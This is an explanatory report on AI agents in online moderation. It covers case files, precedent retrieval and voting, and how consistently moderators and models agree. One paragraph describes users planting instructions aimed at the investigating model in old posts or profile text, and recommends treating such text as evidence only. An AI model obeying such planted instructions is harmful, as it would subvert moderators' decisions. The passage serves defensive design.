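One argument for human judgment is that a community is entitled to settle its own norms, even if a model would apply them more consistently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that when courts or legislatures fix the meaning of a contested term, identifiable people have to justify the choice, and others can challenge them. When a model fixes the meaning, the power to define it moves to the companies that build and deploy the model. A forum that lets a model decide what "respectful" means may be adopting a company's idea of respect without noticing. That idea can also change without warning when the company updates the model, as the drop in GPT-3.5's recall showed.

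This argument is convincing for conflicts over values, but it does not apply when a decision depends on a missing fact, because whether a video is genuine does not vary from one community to another.

Even when moderation decisions depend on a community's values, its members need to control the norms but don't need to decide every case themselves. They can delegate, as subreddits have long done with AutoModerator. The norms are still theirs if they can see how a model interprets their rules and can change its instructions. They can also keep their exceptions, including rules that they relax at set times.

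A decision does not belong to the community just because a person made it. Moderators on r/changemyview sometimes judged the same comment differently, and in such cases the outcome can depend on who is on duty. The argument that human moderators decide on the community's behalf is weaker still on a platform like Facebook, where a contractor applies a company's policy to strangers and has little claim to speak for them. There, the argument mainly supports having a policy that the company must defend in public.

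A volunteer community's right to settle its own norms matters most when it meets a question it hasn't yet answered. Discussing the case is then valuable apart from the verdict, because it is how the group works out what it wants. That discussion doesn't happen when one moderator clears a queue alone. This is a reason to send a few unsettled cases to several moderators who can talk them through and set a norm, rather than sending every doubtful post to whoever is available.

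## How an agent assembles a case file

Moderators discussing a case need the same facts. At present, each moderator usually collects those facts alone by opening threads, profiles and logs. An agent could collect them once for the whole team and put them in a case file.

### What moderators look for

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied how moderators work in 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. ReD Associates, a research and strategy firm, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation software, ran the study together. The researchers spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members, and followed conversations in some of the moderators' private channels. Nine moderators then joined Jigsaw's engineers and product managers for a two-day workshop.

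These moderators usually looked beyond a post's wording to what the author meant and how the post would affect the community. They drew on five layers of context: the content of the post, the thread around it, the user's role and history, the community's norms, and events across the platform at the time that could raise the stakes. For example, a long-time member of a popular subreddit wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator could tell that the member wasn't planning violence, but remembered that the phrase had started fights before and removed the comment without warning the member.

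At the workshop, several moderators independently sketched a "user summary" showing when someone joined, what they had posted recently, which other communities they used and what moderators had done about them before. Abonizio and colleagues conclude that moderators want software to surface relevant context, summarise decisions in similar cases and flag patterns moderators have learned to notice. They add that moderators weren't asking for automatic removal.

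That last finding partly depends on what moderators were asked. When the researchers asked directly about the future of AI in moderation, most moderators mentioned faster filters, more accurate removals and better spam detection. At the workshop, the organisers instead asked what was hard about the work and who or what helped with it. Even then, one moderator from an area prone to natural disasters said an "overzealous" AI would be fine during a hurricane, when the whole team could lose access.

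Jigsaw also has a stake in the answer because it builds such tools. Customizable Attributes, which came out of this research, uses Google's Gemini models to score how well a comment fits a community's guidelines. The tool is closer to a classifier than to the summaries the moderators sketched. Because of concerns about misuse, Jigsaw gave it to professional trust-and-safety teams but not to volunteers.

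Like the workshop, the survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found a demand for context, with most moderators leaving the queue to look for it. Reddit's newer queue has side panels that show the surrounding discussion and the user's record in that subreddit, but moderators who had these panels still went elsewhere for the same kinds of information.

### From a complaint to a file

The moderators' habits suggest how an agent should work. It needs a trigger, such as a user's report, a filter match or a flag from a model. Android Authority reports that Reddit's Rules Hub can produce such flags if moderators choose review over automatic removal. An agent that investigated every post would be expensive, and it would search the histories of people nobody had complained about. The file should record the trigger, because some reports are malicious. A few of the moderators Bajpai and Chandrasekharan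 surveyed want better ways to spot people who coordinate false reports.

The agent then turns the complaint into specific questions. Without them, an instruction to "gather the context" has no clear stopping point, and the agent would tend to return whatever is easiest to fetch. If someone reports the comment "you people are all the same", the agent needs to find out who "you people" are. Other questions affect only the sanction, such as whether anyone has warned whoever posted the comment before.

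It helps to consider whether a post broke a rule separately from how to respond to it. Abonizio and colleagues distinguish "shielding", or removing harmful content and people, from "shepherding", or coaching members who mean well. In one small Discord server, a long-standing member posted a petition, which the rules prohibited. The moderator removed it and posted a comment explaining the rule. The member's history didn't affect whether the petition broke the rule, but it was a good reason to explain the rule instead of punishing them.

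The team has to decide which records the agent may search. The thread, the community's own log and the moderators' notes are fairly uncontroversial, but moderators disagree about searching posts in other communities, so that needs an explicit setting. An agent can also misread records. One moderator in the survey found up to three log entries for the same piece of content, so an agent that counted entries could count one offence as three. *modmail userinfo*, a tool that compiles summaries of Reddit users for moderators, has an option to wait ten seconds after a ban, because it could otherwise miss a comment that a moderator removed at the same moment.

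After the search, the agent selects and summarises the material. Language models can already condense long comment threads and video transcripts for reviewers, as Kath and colleagues describe. A fair selection includes posts that support the opposite conclusion and gives the total, because four hostile comments out of 600 give a different impression from four hostile comments presented alone.

Every item in the case file should have a link, a date and, where the wording matters, an exact quotation. Ordinary software can then check that the quoted words appear on the linked page. The agent should keep its inferences separate from these items, so that readers don't mistake an inference such as "the author dislikes the moderators" for a record.

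Finally, the agent lists what it could not find, distinguishing records it checked that showed nothing ("no earlier warnings") from records it could not check ("the log did not load"). A summary that omits both makes them look the same. Sakib and colleagues found that even the best model missed many of the pages that held the evidence, so the file should also list the pages the agent opened. Whether the agent should recommend a decision is a separate question, because a recommendation can influence the reviewer.

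### One phrase, several histories

In a Reddit community about gender and identity, someone answered a post about queer experiences with a long personal story that included the words "I'm a real woman". The commenter could have been affirming their own identity or insulting trans women. A moderator checked the commenter's history and found activity in anti-trans communities. The moderators concluded that the comment was probably transphobic, and removed the comment and the commenter under a "no discrimination" rule.

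The table shows what an agent's file on this case might contain, with invented details where Abonizio and colleagues give none.

| Part of the file | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the author mean to exclude trans women? | Report citing the "no discrimination" rule |
| Content | The phrase appears once, near the end. The rest of the comment does not mention trans people. | The comment |
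| Thread | The original post invites personal stories. Two members replied that the phrase made them feel unwelcome. | The post and both replies |
| User, in this community | Six earlier comments in two years, with no removals or warnings. | Moderation log and moderators' notes |
| User, elsewhere | 14 comments in three months in a community that campaigns against trans rights. In 11 of them, the author calls trans women men. | Links to all 14, with quotations |
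| Community | Moderators removed four comments that contrasted "real women" with trans women. They restored one in which a trans woman used the phrase about herself. | Five log entries |
| Moment | No other community appears to have linked to the thread. | Search for links |
| Gaps | The author has deleted three comments, which the agent could not read. The agent did not search other websites. | List of pages opened |

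A moderator with this file would probably reach the same conclusion as the real moderators did. The author's clean record in this community doesn't change what the phrase meant, but it might be a reason for a warning instead of a ban.

If the author had spent a year in this community encouraging people through their transitions, the phrase would look like a statement about the author's own identity, and the comment should stay up. The agent could show this by quoting the encouragement, without recording whether the author is trans.

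In another version, the author's 14 comments argue against the members of the anti-trans community. A summary that listed only the communities the author uses would look the same as in the original case, even though the comments mean the opposite. Abonizio and colleagues say only that the real author was active in such spaces, not what the author wrote there.

If the author had joined yesterday, more searching would not help because there would be no history to examine. The moderator could ask the author what they meant, or go by how an ordinary member would understand the phrase.

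### Norms that differ from the rules

Abonizio and colleagues found "release valves" in all 13 communities, meaning times or places where moderators relaxed the written rules. A subreddit that banned self-promotion allowed it on "Promo Fridays". A Discord server about UFOs prohibited spam and personal attacks but had a conflict-resolution channel where members called each other names, often for hours. Moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there. An agent given only the published rules would have reported most messages in that channel as violations.

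Some of these exceptions are easy to write down, since a channel or a weekday is a clear condition. But a model may not follow a written exception. *GMP* (2026) gave models different rule sets for different settings. GPT-4.1 was right about 72% of the shopping reviews it flagged, but only 51% of the comments it flagged in esports chat, where the rules allowed insults. It may have reacted to offensive-sounding words and given the rule too little weight. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a team that allows such exceptions should test for this problem before relying on an agent.

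When norms are unwritten, the agent can study moderators' past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla found that similar past decisions can help a model identify which rule a comment broke. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) uses patterns across many decisions to extract short expressions that predict which comments a community's moderators remove. These expressions can reveal criteria that the rules don't mention, but the method doesn't use the preceding comments. Moderators had also removed half of the comments in its data, compared with typically about 5% on Reddit.

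Suppose a phrase is four times as common in removed comments as in others. In a sample split evenly between removed and other comments, 80% of the comments that contain the phrase are removals. If moderators remove only 5% of all comments, about 17% of all comments that contain it are removals. An agent that reported the phrase as a sign of a violation would then be wrong most of the time.

A comment that stayed up is also only weak evidence that the community accepts such comments, because a moderator may never have seen it. The log may not contain the reason for a removal. The moderator who removed "snitches get stitches" relied on a memory of earlier fights, and an agent could learn about those fights only by finding the threads.

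Abonizio and colleagues ask whether AI systems should follow the published rules or the norms that moderators actually enforce. An agent given only the rules will disagree with moderators for reasons it has no access to. But the enforced norms include the moderators' prejudices and oversights. In some of the communities, two moderators with the same evidence reached different conclusions depending on their standing, so what looks like a norm may be one senior member's preference.

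In a case file, the agent can report both the written rule and how moderators apply it. For example, it might state that the rules ban self-promotion but that moderators left up 38 of the last 40 promotional posts made on Fridays. A reasonable default for whoever decides the case is to honour unwritten exceptions that spare a user but to punish users only under a published rule, because they can't be expected to obey a rule they have had no chance to read. The agent should still check who benefits from the exceptions. If moderators mostly spare their friends, that is favouritism, and the team should know about it.

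### Whether context improves decisions

Researchers have tested the value of the thread more often than the value of the user's history. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), two groups of paid raters judged 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with three judgments per comment in each group. The group that saw the context called a larger share of the comments toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) found that showing people the parent comment (the one being replied to) usually didn't change the toxicity score. When the score did change, it mostly fell.

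The two results point in opposite directions, but both show that context can change people's judgments. They don't show that context improves those judgments, because neither experiment had a correct answer to compare them with. The raters also weren't moderators applying their own community's rules.

*Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) summarizes the 2020 experiments as finding no evidence that context improved the performance of early classifiers. Kachwala and colleagues measured small gains for GPT-5.2 of 1.2 percentage points from the thread, 1.1 from the original post and 0.4 from labels showing who wrote what. Adding images made no real difference. With everything except the images, the model correctly identified 43.3% of violations, up from 40.9%, and cleared 72.1% of the acceptable comments, up from 69.2%.

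*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, predicting whether a comment would be among the most upvoted in its subreddit. It used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Comment only | With community description | With description and parent comment |
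|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained for the task | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The two small models trained on such comments gained the most from seeing the parent comment. They may have learned local tastes in training, which would help them use the conversation. GPT-4o often misjudged those tastes, dismissing in-jokes in gaming communities as irrelevant and marking comments down for swearing. The results suggest that an agent needs both the thread and examples of what the community values, although upvotes aren't moderation decisions and the comments date from 2016 and 2017.

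User history is harder to assess. The closest test is *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), which asked language models to work out an author's stance on an issue. Every model was more accurate when it saw several tweets by the same author than when it saw only one. In a test with 281 users, most of the gain came from the first three tweets. A few well-chosen posts may therefore be enough to work out what someone meant, although judging a pattern of harassment would take more.

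None of these experiments tested whether moderators or models make better decisions when they have an author's record. Privacy is part of the reason, and it is also why the benchmark by Kachwala and colleagues can't test whether a model detects repeat offenders or people evading a ban. So the type of context that moderators asked for at the workshop has the least evidence that it improves decisions.

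Context can greatly affect how a few comments are read even when the average gain on a benchmark is small, because most comments mean the same thing with or without the thread. "I'm a real woman" is one of the exceptions. This is another reason to send the agent only to cases where a missing fact could change the decision.

### How a file can mislead

The most obvious danger is that the agent makes something up, as models sometimes did in tests by Sakib and colleagues. Checking quotations against their sources would catch some inventions, but a file of real quotations would pass even if the agent had left out those that support the opposite conclusion.

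Kath and colleagues also cite research in which models asked to explain why a text was toxic often censored or omitted the abusive words. A summary might therefore say that a user "made critical remarks about trans women" when the user had called for violence against them. Exact quotations solve this problem but expose moderators to more abuse. Moderators at the workshop asked for content warnings on flagged material, so the file could hide the worst quotations until a moderator clicks on them.

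Old conduct can colour the judgment of a new comment. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) builds this into a detector by giving each user a score:

$$\phi_u = \frac{n_{\text{ok}} - n_{\text{abuse}}}{n_{\text{ok}} + n_{\text{abuse}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{abuse}}$ is the number of the user's comments that count as abusive and $n_{\text{ok}}$ is the number that don't. A user with 80 acceptable comments and 20 abusive ones scores 0.6. The formula doesn't include dates, so the score is the same whether the abuse happened last week or five years ago.

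The score is based on the idea that people who have often been abusive are more likely to be abusive again. That may well be true on average, and it could help decide which posts to check first, but it doesn't show that this comment broke a rule. If a team calculated the score from its own past removals, each doubtful removal would also make the next one more likely. It is safer to use a person's history to interpret a comment only when the words are ambiguous, and otherwise only to choose the sanction. The agent could enforce this by showing the record only after the moderator has decided whether the comment broke a rule.

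A user's membership in other communities is even weaker evidence. People join hostile communities to argue, to do research or out of curiosity. The agent should therefore report what the user wrote there and leave out communities where they wrote nothing relevant.

Searching someone's history also affects their privacy. Stuff (2025) reported in June that Reddit users could now hide activity from their profiles, for example because it was sensitive. Moderators can still see a user's full history for 28 days after the user posts, comments or sends a message in their community. According to PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations*, several moderators consider 28 days too short, because spam accounts often coordinate across communities over longer periods.

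An agent would create the opposite problem by copying a hidden history into a file that outlasts the 28 days. A team could delete everything except the items the decision relied on, which the user may need for an appeal. An agent could also read 600 comments over every minor complaint, which a moderator would rarely do. On a forum about health or sexuality, it would come across a lot that has nothing to do with the case. The questions it starts with should therefore limit what it is allowed to collect.

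Some users will try to mislead the agent. The agent reads far more text than a classifier does, including old posts and profile descriptions, any of which could contain instructions meant for the model. Users could also fill their recent history with harmless posts so that a small sample looks clean. The system should treat everything the agent collects as evidence and never as instructions, and the agent should not be able to change anything while it investigates. If it finds text that appears to address an AI, it should include that text in the file. These precautions won't stop every attempt, so moderators should still open some of the linked sources themselves, even though this uses some of the time the agent saves.

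## Finding and using precedents

The case file on "I'm a real woman" listed five earlier decisions about similar comments. A moderator can read these as background or treat them as precedents, meaning reasons to decide the new case the same way. Precedents are most useful where written rules leave a lot to judgment. A team that can't define trolling may still have decided hundreds of trolling cases. But an agent has to find the relevant decisions among thousands, and the team has to decide how much weight to give them.

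### Case law grounding

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) set out a three-step procedure that a person or a language model can follow to use precedents. They posted a first version in 2023 and published the study in August 2025.

1. Software retrieves the $k$ past cases most similar to the new one. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert}$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
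2. A person or a model marks each retrieved case as applicable or not. A case doesn't apply if it differs from the new one in a way that undermines the argument for the old decision.
3. Each applicable case counts as one vote for its own outcome, and the most common outcome becomes the decision. In a tie, the outcome of the most similar case wins.

Suppose someone in a gaming forum asks for a map, and a user replies, "I drew a map of every shrine, it's free, link here." Another user reports the reply as self-promotion. The software retrieves five past comments.

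| Past comment | Similarity | Outcome | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I drew a map of every cave, link here" | 0.88 | Removed | No, the link led to a shop |
| "Since you asked, here's my free quest checklist" | 0.84 | Kept | Yes |
| "Free map of the whole island, link here" | 0.81 | Removed | No, the author had posted it in 12 threads |
| "I made a spreadsheet of drop rates, link here" | 0.77 | Kept | Yes |
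| "I made a free damage calculator, link here" | 0.72 | Removed | Yes |

Of the three applicable cases, two support keeping the comment and one supports removing it. If all five cases had counted, the forum would have removed the comment by three to two, so the second step changes the result. That step also depends on facts that aren't in the comments, such as where a link led.

Oddly, when no retrieved case applies, Chen and Zhang treat all of them as tied, so the decision follows the most similar case. Here that would be the case of the map with the link to a shop, even though the moderator has just rejected that case as irrelevant.

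### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang tested the procedure with 95 participants and retrieved 15 past cases each time. In one task, 35 users of three subreddits decided whether to keep or remove comments, and a decision counted as accurate if it matched the moderators' original decision. In the other, 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale, and the correct answer was the average rating from earlier raters with similar experience of toxic posts. Some participants used precedents and others used written rules. A language model did the same tasks both ways.

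The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with written rules.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets of them | +19.1 | +20.8 |

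These gains are large, but the moderation results for people come from only 10 comments in r/Coronavirus, 20 in r/Games and 30 in r/AmItheAsshole. The scoring also favours precedents, because the same moderators supplied both the past cases and the correct answers. A high score therefore means that the procedure reproduced what those moderators tended to do, including their mistakes.

On r/AmItheAsshole, users judge each other's personal conflicts. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less there because its moderators tend to leave ambiguous comments up, but they don't have enough data to test this.

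The best number of cases to retrieve also varied. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in r/Games. A team can't easily find its own best number without cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

### Binding and advisory precedents

After marking the past cases, the human participants gave their own verdict, which could differ from the result of the vote. This made it possible to compare binding precedents, which determine the decision, with advisory ones, which the person can ignore.

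In the four groups where binding precedents beat written rules, advisory precedents did not do significantly better than the rules. Apparently, people could pick out relevant cases and then reach a conclusion those cases didn't support. On r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, advisory precedents raised accuracy by a significant 20.0 points, while binding ones made no significant difference.

This is a problem for any tool that only displays similar cases, including a case file with a row for past decisions. Moderators at the Jigsaw workshop wanted summaries of such decisions, but reading them may not make anyone more accurate. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Chen and Zhang compared each version with written rules and did not report testing the versions directly against each other. The participants were also ordinary users, whereas an experienced moderator may have good reasons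 to disagree with the vote.

Courts have found positions in between. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes a 2022 US Supreme Court opinion that calls following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". It also cites a 1929 argument that precedent might work better if establishing one took a long series of similar decisions. A moderation tool could borrow both ideas by showing the outcome when several past decisions agree and asking any moderator who departs from it to give a reason. Chen and Zhang didn't test such a design, but it would at least make moderators notice when their verdict conflicts with the cases they have just marked as relevant.

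### Tests with newer models

Chen and Zhang used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date. The model judged each past case separately because the 15 cases wouldn't all fit into one prompt. Most later studies show a model several cases at once and let it decide, which makes the precedents advisory.

Mazzoni and Failla found larger gains from past cases on Facebook's hate speech policy than on subreddit rules. The task was to name which of 41 policies a sentence broke, if any. Given all the policies, Jev was right 29.4% of the time, and adding five similar past cases raised this to 51.6%. When given past cases without any policy text, Jev did slightly better with arbitrary codes in place of the policies' names (52.5%) than with the real names (50.9%). This suggests that Jev was largely matching the new sentence to old ones, without relying on what the rules were about.

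*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with binding precedents, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. The system decides each new case by a vote among the 16 most similar past cases, and no language model makes the final decision. The researchers tested it on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Average recall across the levels was 83.9%, compared with about 50% for a Qwen 3.5 model that had the policy but no past cases. However, the system drew on 40,000 labelled cases, far more than most volunteer communities could collect on one subject.

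Precedents can also make a good model worse. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and other claims, along with the written policy and three nearly identical past cases for each request. One request came from a guest who wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never approved it in six runs when the past cases were labeled "deny", but approved it every time when the same cases were labeled "approve".

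Across all the requests, changing the labels raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Warning it that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the labels, but Yao and colleagues found no such effect in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Precedents can still skew a model's decisions when their outcomes are hidden. Without labels, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. A borderline request may look weak next to a strong one. Similarly, a borderline comment might look worse to a model that a moderation tool has just shown several clearly acceptable comments.

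With the policy alone, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human reviewers 94.9% of the time. Retrieving correctly labelled past cases lowered its agreement by 15.4 points. This comparison favours the policy-only decisions because the reviewers also used only the policy, and the researchers wrote the past cases themselves. Still, the contrast with the moderation studies makes sense, because precedents can supply local knowledge that a subreddit's rules leave out. A refund policy lists its criteria, so a strong model may not need precedents to apply it.

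### When similar cases are not alike

An embedding can be used to measure how similar two texts are, but similar texts can come from quite different circumstances. For example, a user who posts a slur and a user who quotes it to report abuse can write almost the same words. Lu and colleagues tested different bases for comparison on 2,000 posts. Their system caught 64.6% of the unsafe posts when it compared the original text and 72.5% when it compared summaries. It caught 85.2% when a specially trained model extracted each post's main claim, topic and type of expression, and kept the risky passages word for word. An agent could therefore search for precedents using the findings in its case file instead of the comment alone.

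Precedents from other communities are risky even when the rules match. *Decoding the Rule Book* points out that subreddits with the same rule, such as "Be civil", can differ on what violates it. A new community that borrowed an older one's decisions would also adopt the older one's idea of civility.

A new kind of case has no good precedent. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Meta that checks requests to AI image generators against a library of safe and unsafe examples. On one unfamiliar set of requests, it scored 0.229 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. After the researchers added examples of the new kind, it scored 0.791 without any retraining. Such an update takes minutes to hours, but someone first has to notice the gap and label the examples. Lu and colleagues handle new kinds of cases by setting a minimum similarity for each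 precedent. If no past case is close enough, their system sends the post to a person, which is safer than letting the nearest case decide.

Old mistakes can spread too. In January 2022, Meta removed a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone, 16 months after a user had posted it. Meta had wrongly added the image to a "bank", a store of known violations that software uses to remove matching images automatically, so one bad precedent in effect decided every later case involving the image. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions.

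### What a precedent store needs

A moderation log makes a poor precedent store because it often lacks reasons and includes every hasty removal and filter error. If the log were used as precedent, the removal of "fellow europoor here" could become a reason to remove the next such comment. A useful entry for the map case might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | A user replied to a request with a link to a free map they had drawn |
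| Outcome | Kept, 14 March 2026 |
| Rule | Self-promotion, version of January 2026 |
| Reason | The author answered a request and earned nothing from the link |
| Limits | Does not cover paid maps or links posted across many threads |
| Decided by | Three moderators, unanimously |
| Status | In force, due for review in March 2027 |

The reason for a decision matters most, because it lets a later moderator judge whether the precedent applies. It should come from the people who made the decision. In Meta's library of examples, a language model wrote the explanations afterwards, and they may sound convincing without giving the real reasons.

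The date and rule version show which precedents a rule change might affect. When Lu and colleagues tested a policy change, 10,000 of their 50,000 posts needed new labels. With an updated store, their system's average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. The recall of a language model that kept using the old examples fell from about 65% to 54%. Updating a store avoids retraining a model, but people still have to reconsider the old decisions.

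A team also needs a way to overrule a precedent. It should mark the entry as overruled and link it to the new decision instead of deleting it, so that users and moderators can see why similar comments had different outcomes. It should then look for recent decisions that relied on the old entry.

Successful appeals are a good sign that an entry needs review. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some Meta teams use to pause enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, so people can recheck them. Meta also moves wrongly banked images to "ignore" banks, which protect them from future removal. But Meta declined to publish error rates for each policy, so outsiders can't tell how well these measures work.

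Adding a precedent should take more than one moderator's decision, since it will affect people who aren't part of the original case. Decisions made by an AI alone should not become precedents, because the AI could then cite its own mistake as a reason to repeat it. A small team might require two moderators to agree, and could add only cases that raise a new question. Lu and colleagues warn against storing many near-identical cases, as these can outweigh all the others and multiply the effect of a single labelling error. When a group of precedents all support the same decision, the team can replace them with a written rule. *CHAIRO* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts such rules from similar cases and their outcomes.

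Ordinary members could also take part. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), community members discuss and vote on whether to allow a specific case, whatever the current rules are. In *Botender* (2025), software generates cases to find out where members disagree about how a community's bot should behave. A team could use invented cases like these to set a precedent before a real user's post depends on it.

### The Oversight Board's precedents

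Most communities lack the resources to control what becomes a precedent as carefully as the Oversight Board does. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a committee sets the criteria for choosing cases, which can include their "precedential impact". A panel decides each standard case and explains its reasons in public. Before the decision becomes final, all members see it, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. Earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" in substantially similar cases under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), so they have more weight than advice but don't strictly bind later panels.

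The decisions have a more limited effect on Meta's everyday enforcement. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post itself, and it extends the ruling to identical content in a parallel context where feasible. *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (Bickert, 2021) gives the example of an image that the Board wants removed. Meta may remove other posts that share the image with the same sentiment, but would leave up a post that condemns it. For content that is only similar, Meta considers the Board's nonbinding policy recommendations.

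This leaves room for the same error to recur. One of the Oversight Board's first decisions, in January 2021, concerned a breast cancer awareness post that Meta had removed by mistake. In 2025, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, fifteen users appealed after Meta removed similar posts. The Board handled these appeals as a summary decision, a procedure for cases in which Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects them. Fifteen appeals don't show how common such removals were, but the earlier decision hadn't prevented them. A new post about breast cancer isn't identical to the old one, so the precedent protects it only if Meta also changes the rules or software that reviewers and classifiers use.

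## Treating like cases alike

Moderation is consistent when cases that are alike in every way relevant to the rules get the same decision. The fifteen users who appealed over breast cancer posts had an obvious complaint, because the Oversight Board had dealt with the same mistake four years earlier.

Consistency differs from accuracy, which is how often decisions are correct. If AutoModerator removes every comment containing "europoor", it is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong to remove "fellow europoor here". Two moderators who are each right about 90% of cases must agree on at least 80%, because they can only differ where one of them is wrong. But moderators who agree on 80% of cases could be making the same mistakes. A grey-zone case may have no correct answer, but a user can still reasonably expect the same treatment as the last person who posted the same thing.

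### Where the variation comes from

Moderators disagree with each other, as they did on r/changemyview. One moderator can also judge the same comment differently at different times, perhaps because they are tired or have become used to a certain kind of insult. This inconsistency rarely appears in logs, since moderators seldom get the same comment twice.

Communities often have legitimate reasons to moderate the same content differently. If a gaming server allows a joke that a bereavement forum removes, the cases aren't alike, because the members joined under different norms. A company that applies one policy to everybody can't use this defence when two of its reviewers disagree.

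A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can reach different decisions on the same post. Engineers can mostly prevent this by setting the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero, as Majumdar and colleagues did. Decisions can still change when someone rewords the prompt or replaces the model.

Dividing the work between AI and people adds another source of variation. Suppose a system removes comments that score above 0.90 and sends other flagged comments to moderators. Two almost identical insults score 0.91 and 0.89. The system removes the first, and a moderator leaves the second up. The software and the moderator may each be consistent, but the two users get different outcomes because of a tiny difference in score.

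### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two moderators agree. Suppose they both review the same 100 comments.

| | Second moderator removes | Second moderator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First moderator removes** | 20 | 10 |
| **First moderator keeps** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 comments, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each moderator removes 30% of the comments. If they chose those comments at random, they would both remove 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and both keep 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

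$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the moderators agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. These two moderators achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. If the moderators agreed on removing only 2 comments, agreed on keeping 78 and split on 20 as before, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would drop to 0.05. Almost all of their agreement would then be about which comments to keep.

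Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. Two researchers on Majumdar and colleagues' team independently labelled all 4,000 Bluesky posts and reached a kappa of 0.81, which is high. Two of the team's researchers also judged whether Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.5 had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, with "both" and "neither" as options. Their kappa was 0.27. One of these posts was a crude insult aimed at Christ and the reader, which Gemma had labelled "intolerance" and Qwen "rude". One researcher preferred Gemma's label and the other accepted both. A team that measures agreement on ordinary posts will therefore learn little about agreement on hard ones.

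### Users, software and professionals on the same comments

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared three groups of decisions on ten real comments from AOL's comment sections. OpenWeb, which runs those sections, uses software that either publishes a comment and has a moderator check it afterwards, or holds it until a moderator approves it. A paid moderator had made the final decision on each of the ten comments. Later, 863 registered users said whether they would leave each comment up or remove it, which produced 8,588 judgments.

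The users chose to leave comments up 66% of the time. The software had published seven of the ten, and the professionals had approved five.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Users and software | 64.7% | 0.19 |
| Users and professionals | 54.3% | 0.09 |
| Software and professionals | 60% | 0.20 |

(The last kappa is calculated from Barnoy's counts.) The professionals blocked exactly half of the comments. Someone flipping a coin would have agreed with them 50% of the time on average, and the users did only slightly better. Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the software than with the professionals, and 118 agreed more often with the professionals.

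This doesn't mean the software was more accurate. The software could be lenient because a person would later check any comment it published. The users saw only the text of each comment, without the thread or the article. The sample was also only ten comments, so a different decision on one would change the agreement between software and professionals by ten percentage points. OpenWeb ran the survey itself and paid some of the research expenses.

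In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, users said it was toxic but not enough to justify removing it. Some of these users may have agreed with the professionals about the comment and disagreed only about whether to remove it. Teams that record only "keep" or "remove" can't tell whether people disagree about the comment or about the sanction, and the two disagreements need different remedies. For example, a clearer definition of a personal attack won't help if everyone already agrees that the comment is one.

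### Equally accurate models that disagree

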